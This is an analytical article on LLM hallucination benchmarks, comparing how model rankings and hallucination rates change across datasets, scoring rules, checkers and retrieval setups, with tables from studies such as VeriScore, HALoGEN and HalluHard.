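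TRUE's one-document rule, which probably hurts HotpotQA most, also makes the result depend on phrasing. One HotpotQA question asks where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. If one paragraph names the director as Adriana Trigiani and another places Trigiani in Greenwich Village, the sentence "The director of *Big Stone Gap* is based in Greenwich Village" fails because neither paragraph supports it alone. A model that writes the two facts as separate sentences passes. The rule also affects ASQA. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) had an entailment model pick the source of sentences from ASQA's reference answers, with similar-looking passages mixed in. It picked a passage from the right question only 58.5% of the time, compared with about 79% for simple word overlap. They attribute this to ASQA sentences combining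 several passages.

Stolfo searched the whole training corpora of Pythia and Silo. For MPT and Falcon, whose training texts are similar, he substituted the partial corpus mentioned earlier, a public web collection called C4. This difference mainly affects comparisons between model families, but it could also affect comparisons between datasets if C4 covers the topics of some better than those of others. A smaller difference is the number of worked examples, which was two for ASQA and three for the other datasets.

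Imperfect search should raise the ungrounded rate on ASQA, single-document checking should raise it on HotpotQA, and lucky guesses should raise it on StrategyQA. These effects could partly cancel out and make the datasets look more alike than they are. The study therefore shows that these models wrote ungrounded text on all three datasets, but not how much the dataset alone changes the rate. Checker error probably doesn't explain most of the ungrounded text, since 40 of the 50 sentences were false.

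### The same number of documents, but not the same chance of an answer

Some of the later studies described here remove one or two of these differences, but none removes all of them. Many studies still use the same few datasets. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) lists 26 papers that use ASQA, 22 that use ELI5 and 11 that use QAMPARI, whose questions call for a list of names.

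In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) scored models on all three of these datasets and on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts. They fixed two of the problems in Stolfo's design by giving models five retrieved documents on every dataset and having the checker read all the documents that a statement cites together. They report citation F1, which combines the share of statements that their citations support with the share of citations that are useful. A higher score is better. A true and supported statement still fails if the model cites the wrong document, so citation F1 isn't the reverse of a hallucination rate.

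Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) used the same scoring to test a training method in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. They took models already trained on GPT-4's answers and added reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, citations that support the answer, and justified refusals. The table gives citation F1 before and after that step.

| Model | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
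|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4b | 75.8 → 81.9 | 40.8 → 36.9 | 34.7 → 51.7 |
| Qwen-3-8b | 80.7 → 89.3 | 50.9 → 40.8 | 38.7 → 53.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b | 82.8 → 82.8 | 47.3 → 40.9 | 44.8 → 46.3 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 85.1 → 89.5 | 50.6 → 44.6 | 48.9 → 64.4 |

Before the extra training step, every model scores at least 29 points higher on ASQA than on either of the other datasets. The models' ranking before this step varies less; it is the same on ASQA and ELI5, but on QAMPARI Qwen-3-8b moves from third to first by a fraction of a point. The training made citations worse for all four models on QAMPARI but better for all four on ELI5.

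The five documents contain at least part of the answer for 610 of 948 ASQA questions (64%), but for only 295 of 1,000 QAMPARI questions and 207 of 1,000 ELI5 questions. The gap in levels may therefore reflect more than how hard the questions are. When the documents have no answer, a model should refuse, and refusals do not count towards citation F1. A model that answers anyway often has little it can properly cite.

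Sim and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning without first training the models on GPT-4's answers. In this setup, Qwen-3-8b answered 71% of ASQA questions and 34% of ELI5 questions, and its citation F1 was 14 points lower on ELI5. The other three models answered at least 98% of the questions in both datasets, and their citation F1 was 32 to 43 points lower on ELI5. This is weak evidence because only one model left many questions unanswered, but it is consistent with the idea that unanswerable questions account for much of the gap between ASQA and ELI5.

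Refusals can also affect which method looks best. Song, Sim and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7b with ordinary prompting and after training with FRONT, a method for improving citations. The prompted version scored higher on ASQA (75.5 against 58.3) but lower on ELI5 (44.1 against 56.6). The FRONT version answered 58% of the ELI5 questions and the prompted version 83%, so their ELI5 scores cover different questions. The documents for ASQA and QAMPARI also come from Wikipedia, while those for ELI5 come from a web crawl searched with a different method.

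### How the documents are trimmed

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) shows more directly how much the supplied text matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from ASQA and from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and a single checker tested whether the text cited for each claim supports it. Mody first gave the model all the available text, then trimmed it to about a quarter in several ways, including reranking and extraction, which use different models to pick the most relevant text.

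| Text given to the model | Unsupported claims, ASQA | Unsupported claims, QASPER |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 44% | 53% |
| Reranked | 36% | 59% |
| Extracted sentences | 46% | 48% |
| Extracted sentences, near-duplicates merged | 46% | 45% |

QASPER looks harder by 9 percentage points with the full text and by 23 points with reranking, but the gap disappears with merged sentences. The questions, the model and the checker are the same throughout, so there is no single dataset effect, and the difference between the two datasets depends on how the retrieval system is set up.

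Even the comparison with the full text is unequal, because ASQA comes with five retrieved passages and QASPER with an entire paper, which averages about 4,700 tokens. The checker processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so it may cut off part of the evidence, and nobody has compared its outputs on these answers with human judgments. I trust the large change from reranking more than the exact rates. Mody also found that citation precision changed significantly in opposite directions, rising from 0.51 to 0.69 on ASQA and falling from 0.48 to 0.39 on QASPER.

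The choice of evidence source can matter even more. In another version, a second model summarized the ASQA passages, and Qwen answered from the summary. The checker found 17% of claims unsupported when it used the summary as evidence, but 88% when it used the original sentences that it could match to the summary. Many of the failures in the second check may come from the matching, which looks for a single source sentence that supports each piece of the summary. Still, neither figure would be comparable with a rate from a study that used the other kind of evidence.

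### Two legal codes and a second set of questions

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares eight systems that retrieve legal text before answering. Each combines one of two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) or E5 (which matches meaning), with one of four language models. The systems answered questions in English about the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Because both the language and the law differ, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

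Whether the GDPR or the civil code is harder depends on whether hallucination is measured per claim or per response. GPT-4 with BM25 had a claim-level hallucination rate of 2.9% on the GDPR and 4.1% on the civil code, but its response-level rates were 30.9% and 15.5%. Its answers averaged 13.5 claims on the GDPR and 6.9 on the civil code, so the reversal looks like a real-data example of the length effect calculated earlier.

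The order of the systems is only moderately similar on the two codes. By claim-level rate, 21 of the 28 possible pairs of systems are in the same order on both, for a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.50. GPT-5 with BM25 has the lowest rate on both. Llama3-8B with BM25 rises from 4.6% on the GDPR to 17.9% on the civil code, while the same model with E5 rises only from 9.5% to 11.2%. The search method therefore affects both a system's rate and how much that rate rises when the dataset changes.

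Das and colleagues then kept the two codes and changed the questions, using 142 new ones that a legal expert wrote by hand. These are the response-level rates on the civil code for two systems that both use BM25:

| Model | Original questions | Expert's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 33.8% |

GPT-5 goes from clearly better to much worse. The expert wrote more questions with a false premise, but that can't fully explain the change, because GPT-5's rate on general research questions alone rose from 10.2% to 30.8%. The order of these two systems also reverses on the GDPR, but the difference on the new questions there is only three answers out of 71. With E5, GPT-4 has the lower rate on both sets of questions for both codes.

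Das and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent. That is mostly fair for the broad gap between the GPT and Llama models, but plainly not for this pair. They also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. By their definitions, this rate can't be higher than the ordinary rate, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code the stricter rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. The paper does not explain this, which is a reason for some caution about its results.

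### Human labels instead of a checker

All of these comparisons use automatic checkers, and a checker that works on one dataset may fail on another. Ding and colleagues measured how often an entailment model scores a supported sentence higher than an unsupported one. It did so 90% of the time on short claims from one dataset and 53% of the time on long answers from another. Guessing would give 50%. A shared procedure can therefore create a measured difference between datasets by itself.

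RAGTruth, a collection of answers from 2023-era models, avoids this because people marked the unsupported and contradicted words by hand. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports how often six models hallucinated on the 989 questions in RAGTruth's question-answering part, from 4.4% of answers for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. RAGTruth also has a summarization part, and *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) lists hallucination counts for two models on both parts. Mistral-7B hallucinated in 40% of its answers and 65% of its summaries, and Llama-2-7B in 51% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

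Mistral-7B is therefore better at one task and worse at the other, and no automatic checker was involved in this result. The labels don't show why, but answer length is one possible explanation, since the rates are calculated per response.

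## Model rankings compared across kinds of question

When a study compares two models on two datasets, as in the RAGTruth example, the models either keep their order or swap. With more models, some pairs usually keep their order while others swap, and rank correlation summarizes in one number how closely the two rankings agree.

Song and colleagues scored these four models, among others, with VeriScore in June 2024. Higher scores are better, and each model's rank among the four is in brackets.

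| Model | Biographies | ShareGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7 (1) | 51.5 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.7 (2) | 51.6 (2) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 30.0 (3) | 54.8 (1) |
| Gemma-2B | 4.6 (4) | 27.6 (4) |

Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that keep their order between the two columns minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. Gemma-2B comes last in both columns, so the three pairs that include it keep their order. The other three pairs all swap, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0.

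Spearman's rho uses the difference d between a model's two ranks. For n models without ties, rho is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The four differences are 2, 0, 2 and 0, so rho is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2. Both measures equal 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the gaps. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are 0.1 points apart on ShareGPT, which is effectively a tie, but their swap counts as much as any other. If GPT-4o had scored 0.2 points higher, tau would have been 0.33.

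### Sixteen models on six sets of prompts

Song and colleagues compared 16 models from 2023 and early 2024, all long out of date. They gave each model 50 prompts from each of six domains and scored the answers with F1@K, which combines the share of claims that are supported with how close the number of supported claims comes to a target. Besides the datasets already described, they used history questions from the Reddit forum AskHistorians and passages from recent non-fiction books, which the models had to continue. These are the results for six models in four of the domains.

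| Model | LongFact (K = 32) | Biographies (K = 26) | ELI5 (K = 21) | ShareGPT (K = 11) | Average of all six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 51.5 | 66.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.6 | 52.7 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 78.0 | 47.6 | 64.9 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 58.8 | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 70.3 | 14.1 | 57.9 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
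| Gemma-2B | 60.7 | 4.6 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Tau with the average, all 16 models | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.56 | |

Scores in different columns are not comparable because K differs by domain, so GPT-4o's drop from 86.7 on LongFact to 51.5 on ShareGPT does not simply reflect a rise in hallucination. But precision does not depend on K, and GPT-4o's precision also fell, from 85% on LongFact to 54% on biographies and 49% on ShareGPT.

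The correlations in the bottom row are somewhat inflated, because each domain is part of the average it is compared with. Leaving the biography scores out of the average lowers its correlation with biographies from 0.83 to 0.77. Leaving out ShareGPT makes no difference, because the 16 models stay in the same order.

Comparing the domains with each other is a more direct test. In the published scores, ELI5 and AskHistorians have a tau of 0.82, the highest of the 15 pairs of domains. This is unsurprising, since both consist of questions that Reddit users asked in the hope of a long explanation. The lowest tau is 0.39, for ShareGPT with either biographies or AskHistorians. Between biographies and ShareGPT, 83 of the 120 pairs of models keep their order, 36 swap and one is tied on ShareGPT. Using biographies to decide which of two models is more factual on ShareGPT prompts would therefore give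 the wrong answer about 30% of the time.

Some of those swaps mean little because 11 of the 16 models scored close together on ShareGPT, between 48.6 and 54.8. The same 11 ranged from 14.1 to 56.7 on biographies. With 50 prompts per domain, a few unusual answers could reorder much of the ShareGPT list, and Mistral's 3.3-point lead over GPT-4o may be due to chance.

The scoring rule may also bring the models' ShareGPT scores closer together. An answer with no supported claims scores zero, even if the user wanted a poem or advice and the answer contained nothing that could be false. Such prompts would lower every model's score for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

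### Accuracy and length in the rankings

F1@K favors longer answers, up to a point, and a model that writes long answers in one domain tends to do so in others. Some of the agreement between domain rankings could therefore be due to answer length. Ranking the same 16 models by precision alone gives lower correlations for the three pairs of domains below.

| Domains | Tau for F1@K | Tau for precision |
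|---|---|---|
| ELI5 and AskHistorians | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Biographies and ELI5 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Biographies and ShareGPT | 0.39 | 0.29 |

So combining accuracy with length does not create the disagreement between domains and, if anything, makes it look smaller. Mistral also has higher precision than GPT-4o on ShareGPT (54.0% against 49.3%), even though GPT-4o's answers there are longer, averaging 28 sentences to Mistral's 19.

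Two versions of GPT-3.5 show how much length matters. The June 2023 version wrote about 16 sentences per answer and the November 2023 version about 9. The June version has higher F1@K in all six domains, but the November version has higher precision in three of them. On LongFact and biographies, its precision is the highest of all 16 models.

Song and colleagues also tested the models on FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short answers, but left it out of the main comparison. Claude 3 Haiku scored 77.9 and GPT-4o scored 58.2. K was only 4, and Haiku averaged 5.5 claims per answer, while GPT-4o, which often gave just the answer, averaged 3.4.

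Even without the length target, the order of GPT-4o and Haiku depends on how precision is averaged. When all claims are pooled, 74.7% of GPT-4o's are supported, compared with 72.7% of Haiku's. When precision is calculated for each answer and then averaged, Haiku leads by 75.3% to 67.9%. GPT-4o may have given more answers from which the extractor took no claims, which would lower the average over answers but not the pooled share.

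### The model-by-dataset interaction

Rank correlation shows that orders differ, but not which model does unexpectedly well or badly on which domain. An interaction measures this in points. It is the part of a score left over after allowing for how good the model is on average and how high scores in the domain are on average:

residual = score − model mean − domain mean + grand mean

The grand mean is the average of all the scores, and the formula adds it back because subtracting the other two means removes it twice. For the same four models on biographies, ELI5 and ShareGPT, the grand mean is 46.0. GPT-4o averages 60.0 across the three domains, and the four models average 46.4 on ShareGPT. If GPT-4o had the same advantage in every domain, it would score 60.0 + 46.4 − 46.0, or about 60.3, on ShareGPT. It scored 51.5, so its residual is −8.8.

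| Residual | Biographies | ELI5 | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +6.8 | +2.1 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +6.8 | −2.2 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | −7.9 | +1.3 | +6.6 |
| Gemma-2B | −5.7 | −1.2 | +6.9 |

Mistral's average is 12.1 points below GPT-4o's, so it was expected to trail by that much on ShareGPT. It led by 3.3 points instead, so the two models' residuals differ by 15.4 points.

A model can have a positive residual on a dataset and still do badly there. Gemma has the largest residual on ShareGPT but comes last by a wide margin. It is less far behind than usual because the scores on ShareGPT are closer together. Some of the interaction in this table therefore comes from differences in spread, which change the gaps between models but not their order. Only part of the interaction, such as Mistral overtaking GPT-4o, affects the choice of model.

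The residuals also contain sampling noise. Each cell is based on a single set of 50 prompts, so the table cannot show whether GPT-4o has a lasting weakness on ShareGPT prompts or was given an unlucky selection of them. Telling the two apart would require a second set of prompts from the same source. This uncertainty also affects how far any of these rankings carry over to new questions.

### Tasks that call for an answer and tasks that call for refusal

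The six VeriScore domains all reward a model for stating supported facts. *HALoGEN* (January 2025) covers a wider range, with 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, and tests 14 models from 2023 and 2024. In six tasks the model should answer:

- writing Python programs, where the checker looks for imported packages that do not exist
- summarizing news articles
- simplifying a text
- writing biographies
- answering yes/no questions with a justification, such as whether 7411 is prime
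- answering counting questions, such as how many planets start with M, and listing the items

In the other three, the model should decline. One is a request for scientific references that support a false claim. Another is a question about a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The third is a request for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter V.

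*HALoGEN* reports that GPT-4's claim-level hallucination rate ranged from 4% for code to 86% for yes/no questions, though its results table gives 3% for summaries. These rates count different things. In code, the unit is a package name, so a program that imports only real packages counts as free of hallucinations even if it does not run. When a model wrongly says that a prime number is not prime, the units include the word "no" and each false factor.

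The rankings use a utility score instead. On the answering tasks, this is the average share of supported units, with each refusal counted as zero. On the refusal tasks, it is the share of prompts that the model declined. The choice of score matters for models that often refuse to answer. Llama-2-70B hallucinated 34% of the facts in its biographies, compared with 51% for Llama-2-13B. But Llama-2-70B wrote biographies for only 65% of the people, so its utility score is lower (0.43 versus 0.49).

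These Spearman correlations come from the rounded utility scores of the 14 models.

| Tasks | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Biographies and counting questions | 0.95 |
| Summaries and simplified texts | 0.93 |
| Summaries and biographies | 0.73 |
| Biographies and references for false claims | 0.52 |
| Biographies and impossible meetings | 0.44 |
| Biographies and lists with too few items | 0.33 |
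| Impossible meetings and lists with too few items | 0.22 |
| Summaries and code packages | −0.11 |
| Summaries and yes/no questions | −0.46 |

The high correlation between summaries and simplified texts makes sense, since both tasks require staying within a supplied text. They also share a checker, so any bias towards a particular model's style would affect both. The correlation between biographies and counting questions is more surprising, because the two tasks have little in common beyond recalling facts. It is probably the best evidence in *HALoGEN* for a general ability.

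Refusing looks more like a separate skill. Averaged over the answering tasks, Mixtral-8x7B ranks third of the 14 models, but it ranks ninth on the refusal tasks. Llama-3-8B is tied for tenth on answering and ranks fifth on refusing. *HALoGEN* suggests that the Llama and GPT models decline more often because of the training they received after learning to predict text. But a model can be good at refusing one kind of request and bad at refusing another. Mistral-7B declined 67% of lists with too few items, the best score of any model, but only 32% of questions about impossible meetings.

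The lower correlations call for some caution because one unusual model among only 14 can change them a lot. Alpaca 7B has the worst utility score on biographies and by far the best on references. It hardly ever listed any references, and the scoring rules count an answer without references as a refusal. When it did list some, 72% did not exist. Without Alpaca, the correlation between biographies and references rises from 0.52 to 0.90. The scoring gives a model that fails to follow the request the same credit as one that recognizes a false claim, so the original 0.52 is weak evidence about whether refusing is a different skill.

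The two negative correlations are also only weak evidence that one ability comes at the expense of another. The code scores all lie between 0.91 and 0.96, so the models barely differ. Alpaca, again among the leaders, imported only 29 packages in 1,085 programs, while most other models imported well over a thousand.

The yes/no questions have a different flaw, which is that every question in a set has the same correct answer. It is "yes" for the 500 questions about prime numbers, and "no" for the 500 about senators and the 500 about connecting flights. A model that always answered "no" would be right two thirds of the time. RedPajama 3B, one of the smallest models, has the highest utility score, 0.61, and may have got it partly by tending to answer "no".

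The ranking of the top models on the summarization task is also uncertain. Nine models have utility scores between 0.94 and 0.98, and human annotators disagreed with the checker on 9 of 100 claims from summaries. The checker's errors are large enough to change the order of those nine models, but too small to explain Alpaca's score of 0.30.

### Where the errors come from

Rankings might differ between tasks because the errors have different causes. *HALoGEN* searched large text collections for the facts behind each error and sorted the errors into three types:

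- Type A: the correct fact is in the training data, but the model got it wrong anyway.
- Type B: a wrong fact is in the training data, or a correct one that misleads out of context.
- Type C: neither the correct fact nor the wrong one is there, and the model made something up.

Non-existent packages were often type B. Of the 29 that Llama-3-70B imported, 21 appear in the text searched. Some were names of files in somebody's own project, which work only there. Others were old packages that no longer exist, or functions that belong to a larger package. For OLMo, 28 of 73 appear in the text.

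The Llama models' errors about where US senators went to university were mostly type A, because their likely training text commonly included a Wikipedia article with the right answer. Type B errors were rare for prompts about impossible meetings, because the two people's names seldom appeared in the same document. Errors in summaries need another category, since the facts are in the prompt. Of 100 errors by the better summarizers, 83 misstated something in the article and 17 added something that wasn't in it.

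Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* how a model can get a fact wrong after exposure to the right one. They argue that words in the prompt make particular continuations more likely, and that an error occurs when a misleading association is stronger than the correct one. In one example, OLMo-7B is prompted to name a successful singer born in New York. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, although he was born in England. He wrote songs for the film, and the word "never" does not cancel the association.

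If this is right, more training text would reduce some errors but do little for others, and a model could improve on biographies without getting better at naming packages. The link to the rankings is still a guess, because *HALoGEN* did not test whether models with similar kinds of errors also rank similarly. In the package comparison, only OLMo had public training data, so the searches for the Llama and GPT models used other text collections as stand-ins.

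### LongFact compared with Chinese questions

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, compared nine models on 250 LongFact prompts and 250 prompts from LongHalluQA, a Chinese dataset that they built by expanding short factual questions into ones that need long answers. They scored the answers to both sets with the same checker, in which three copies of GPT-4o-mini with different assigned roles debate each claim and then vote. Their F1 score weights claims by importance, with the most weight on claims that appear in the answers of all three reference models and the least on claims that appear in none.

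| Model | F1, LongFact | F1, LongHalluQA | Precision, LongFact | Precision, LongHalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.569 | 0.452 | 0.877 | 0.806 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 0.552 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.529 | 0.479 | 0.838 | 0.773 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.516 | 0.592 | 0.763 | 0.759 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.908 | 0.758 |

When the questions are in Chinese, GPT-4-Turbo falls from first to fifth of the nine models by F1. Models from Chinese developers take the first four places, led by QwQ-32B, which rises from sixth. The two rankings are still moderately similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.44.

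For precision, however, the model rankings on LongFact and LongHalluQA are almost unrelated (tau is −0.06). GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest precision on LongFact and the lowest on LongHalluQA, which accounts for 8 of the 19 swapped pairs. QwQ-32B has the second-lowest precision on LongHalluQA, nearly the same as on LongFact, but leads the Chinese ranking because it covers more of the facts in the reference answers. Ning and colleagues conclude that Chinese models have an advantage in factuality on Chinese questions, but QwQ's advantage is in completeness. A reader who mainly wants to avoid false statements would do better with Doubao, which has the highest precision of the nine models on LongHalluQA.

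The datasets differ in more than language. LongHalluQA includes questions about Chinese culture and starts from different source questions. DeepSeek-V3, one of the tested models, also helped write the dataset. Ning and colleagues instructed the model to choose questions outside its comfort zone, but did not measure whether this worked. Asking the same questions in both languages would have separated the effect of language from that of subject matter.

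### The same two datasets in another study

In a second comparison, Jafari and colleagues tested six models on LongFact, biographies and LongForm, a set of prompts that a language model wrote to fit existing web documents. They measured both precision and recall against documents retrieved for each question. These are the F1 scores.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
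| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 9.4 | 30.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.3 | 27.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 | 36.8 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.8 | 32.2 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 28.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 | 30.7 | 4.2 |

Each dataset has a different leader, but the rankings on biographies and LongForm are similar (tau = 0.73). The same three models take the top places on both, within about a point of one another. The LongFact ranking differs from both, with a tau of −0.07 in each case, and Llama-3.1-70B comes last there.

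In the VeriScore comparison, tau between LongFact and biographies was 0.65. The two studies used the same two sets of prompts, so the prompts alone cannot explain why the rankings agree in one study and not in the other. One difference is that Song and colleagues included very weak models such as Gemma-2B, which rank near the bottom on almost anything and so raise the correlation.

The evidence source probably also matters. Gemini wrote about 60 claims per LongFact answer, twice as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and these were all checked against the same few documents. A longer answer is more likely to include true claims that those documents leave out. Gemini has the highest precision of the six models on biographies (14.1%) and the lowest on LongFact (28.6%). VeriScore searches separately for each claim, which should penalize long answers less.

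Some patterns hold on all three datasets, although the ranking of models changes. Jafari and colleagues found that the models covered the few facts rated most important better than the full set. They also found that most of the models' unsupported claims lacked evidence rather than contradicting it. Every model contradicted the evidence most often on biographies, where an error such as a wrong birth year conflicts directly with the source.

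### The case for a general ability

Song and colleagues and *HALoGEN* both reasonably conclude that no single domain is enough to evaluate factuality. But the VeriScore results also suggest that models' skills are partly shared across domains. All 15 correlations between domains are positive. GPT-4o and GPT-4 take the top two places in five of the six domains, and Gemma-2B comes last in five. Such consistency would be very unlikely if models' skills in different domains were unrelated.

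In the interaction calculation for all 16 models and six domains, about 80% of the variation between models within domains (measured in squared points) comes from some models being better on average than others. The other 20% is interaction between model and domain, including any noise. The 80% depends partly on which models were selected, since 16 equally good models would show almost no average differences.

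A ranking is therefore more likely to hold in another domain when the gap between the models' averages is large. The averages differ by at least 10 points in 56 of the 120 pairs of models. In these pairs, the model with the lower average scores higher in only 7 of 336 comparisons on individual domains (2%). In the other 64 pairs, it scores higher in 84 of 384 (22%). For example, Claude 3 Opus averages 2.7 points more than Mixtral-8x22B but scores lower on both sets of Reddit questions. Both percentages would probably be higher for a domain outside the study, because here too the averages include the domain being checked.

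A model can lose on one domain even to a model with a much lower average. Three of the seven exceptions are on ShareGPT, and two of those are Mistral-7B's wins over GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose averages are 14 and 15 points higher. ShareGPT is also the only one of the six domains that consists of requests people actually made to a chatbot.

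## Current benchmarks and leaderboards that score the same models

Benchmarks from late 2025 and 2026 cover newer models than the VeriScore and *HALoGEN* comparisons, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro appear in more than one of them. A model's hallucination rate and rank still change from test to test, and much of the change comes from differences in the tests' rules.

### HalluHard's four domains

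HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding in Python, Scala, R and Elixir. One legal question is whether a court should admit a witness's account of what a mechanic, now on trial for assault, said about his travel plans. One coding prompt is a request for five Scala libraries for a networking task. After the model's first answer, a second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every turn includes an instruction to cite sources.

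Fan and colleagues tested 17 model configurations. These are the hallucination rates (%) of eight of them, averaged over the three turns.

| Model | Medical guidelines | Research questions | Legal cases | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
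| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9 | 84.1 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.1 | 88.6 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 90.9 | 90.7 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 77.1 |

GPT-5's hallucination rate ranges from 50.3% on coding to 92.8% on medical guidelines, but the coding figure is a response-level rate and the medical one a claim-level rate. If a typical coding answer contained ten library calls with independent errors, a response-level rate of 50% would mean that fewer than 7% of the calls were wrong. The gap between GPT-5's coding and its medical citations would therefore probably be much larger than 42 points if both were measured at the claim level.

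The other three domains use the same scoring unit. Without search, every model's hallucination rate is at least 18 points lower on legal cases than on research questions or medical guidelines. One possible reason, which HalluHard does not test, is that a model can often answer a bar exam question from a well-known rule, while half of the research questions start from rarely cited papers.

The order of the models varies much less across domains than their scores do. For the 15 configurations without search, Kendall's tau between two domains ranges from 0.51 (medical guidelines and coding) to 0.86 (medical guidelines and research questions). The two DeepSeek models account for much of the disagreement over coding. DeepSeek-Reasoner ranks seventh on medical guidelines and last on coding, behind even GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Without the two DeepSeek models, tau between medical guidelines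 and coding rises from 0.51 to 0.69.

### Web search reverses the order of two models

Fan and colleagues tested only GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 both with and without web search. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking has a lower hallucination rate than Opus on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and a higher rate on coding. With search, all four comparisons reverse. Opus's rate is lower by 23 points on research questions, 20 on medical guidelines and only 2.6 on legal cases (33.0% against 35.6%), while GPT-5.2-thinking's is lower by 13 points on coding.

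The rate rose with search in two comparisons, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on coding and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases. Each coding rate comes from 600 answers and each legal rate from at most 1,500 claims, and chance could produce differences of two or three points in samples of that size. Answers from the same conversation also tend to share errors, which makes the samples less informative than their size suggests. A safer reading is that search made no clear difference in these two comparisons. On research questions, Opus's rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% with search, a drop far too large to be chance.

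Fan and colleagues also report how often each check failed on research questions. Because a claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails, subtracting the reference failure rate from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that have a correct reference but unsupported content.

| Share of claims, research questions | GPT-5.2-thinking | with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search |
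|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fails | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Reference is correct, content fails | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Hallucination rate | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

Search nearly eliminated bad references for both models. For Opus, it also halved the share of claims that misreport a real source, but for GPT-5.2-thinking that share hardly changed.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the kind of source each model finds. Claude cites encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT more often cites research papers, many of them PDFs it could not open. If they are right, part of Claude's lead comes from choosing sources it can read, and the lead might shrink if both models could open PDFs. Choosing readable sources is a sensible way to stay grounded, but a researcher who wants the original papers may not prefer the result.

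With search, Opus leads GPT-5.2-thinking by 8 points on HalluHard's published average, but by 15 points on the three claim-level domains alone. Including the coding score narrows the lead.

### GPT-5's rate on LongFact

OpenAI's published rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact is also for models without web browsing, so search does not explain why HalluHard's rates are so much higher. The two tests differ in nearly every other way.

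| | LongFact, as OpenAI scored it | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Around 1% of claims | 53% to 93% of claims for GPT-5, and 50% of coding answers |
| Model | The best results in the GPT-5 family | GPT-5 with reasoning switched off |
| Subjects | 38 topics, mostly well documented online | Law, medical guidelines, famous and obscure papers, code |
| Conversation | One prompt | Three turns |
| Citations | Not required | Required for each factual claim |
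| Evidence | Anything the checker finds on the web | The source that the model cited |
| A claim fails if | It is false | The reference is wrong, or the source does not contain the claim |
| Claims checked | Each claim in the answer | Up to five cited claims per answer |
| Checker | A second model with a web browser | GPT-5-mini, reading retrieved pages and PDFs |
| Who ran the test | The model's developer | University researchers |

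Some of these differences can explain only a little of the gap. Reasoning lowers GPT-5's rate on medical guidelines from 92.8% to 83.8%, still far above 1%. The unit is also the same, except in coding.

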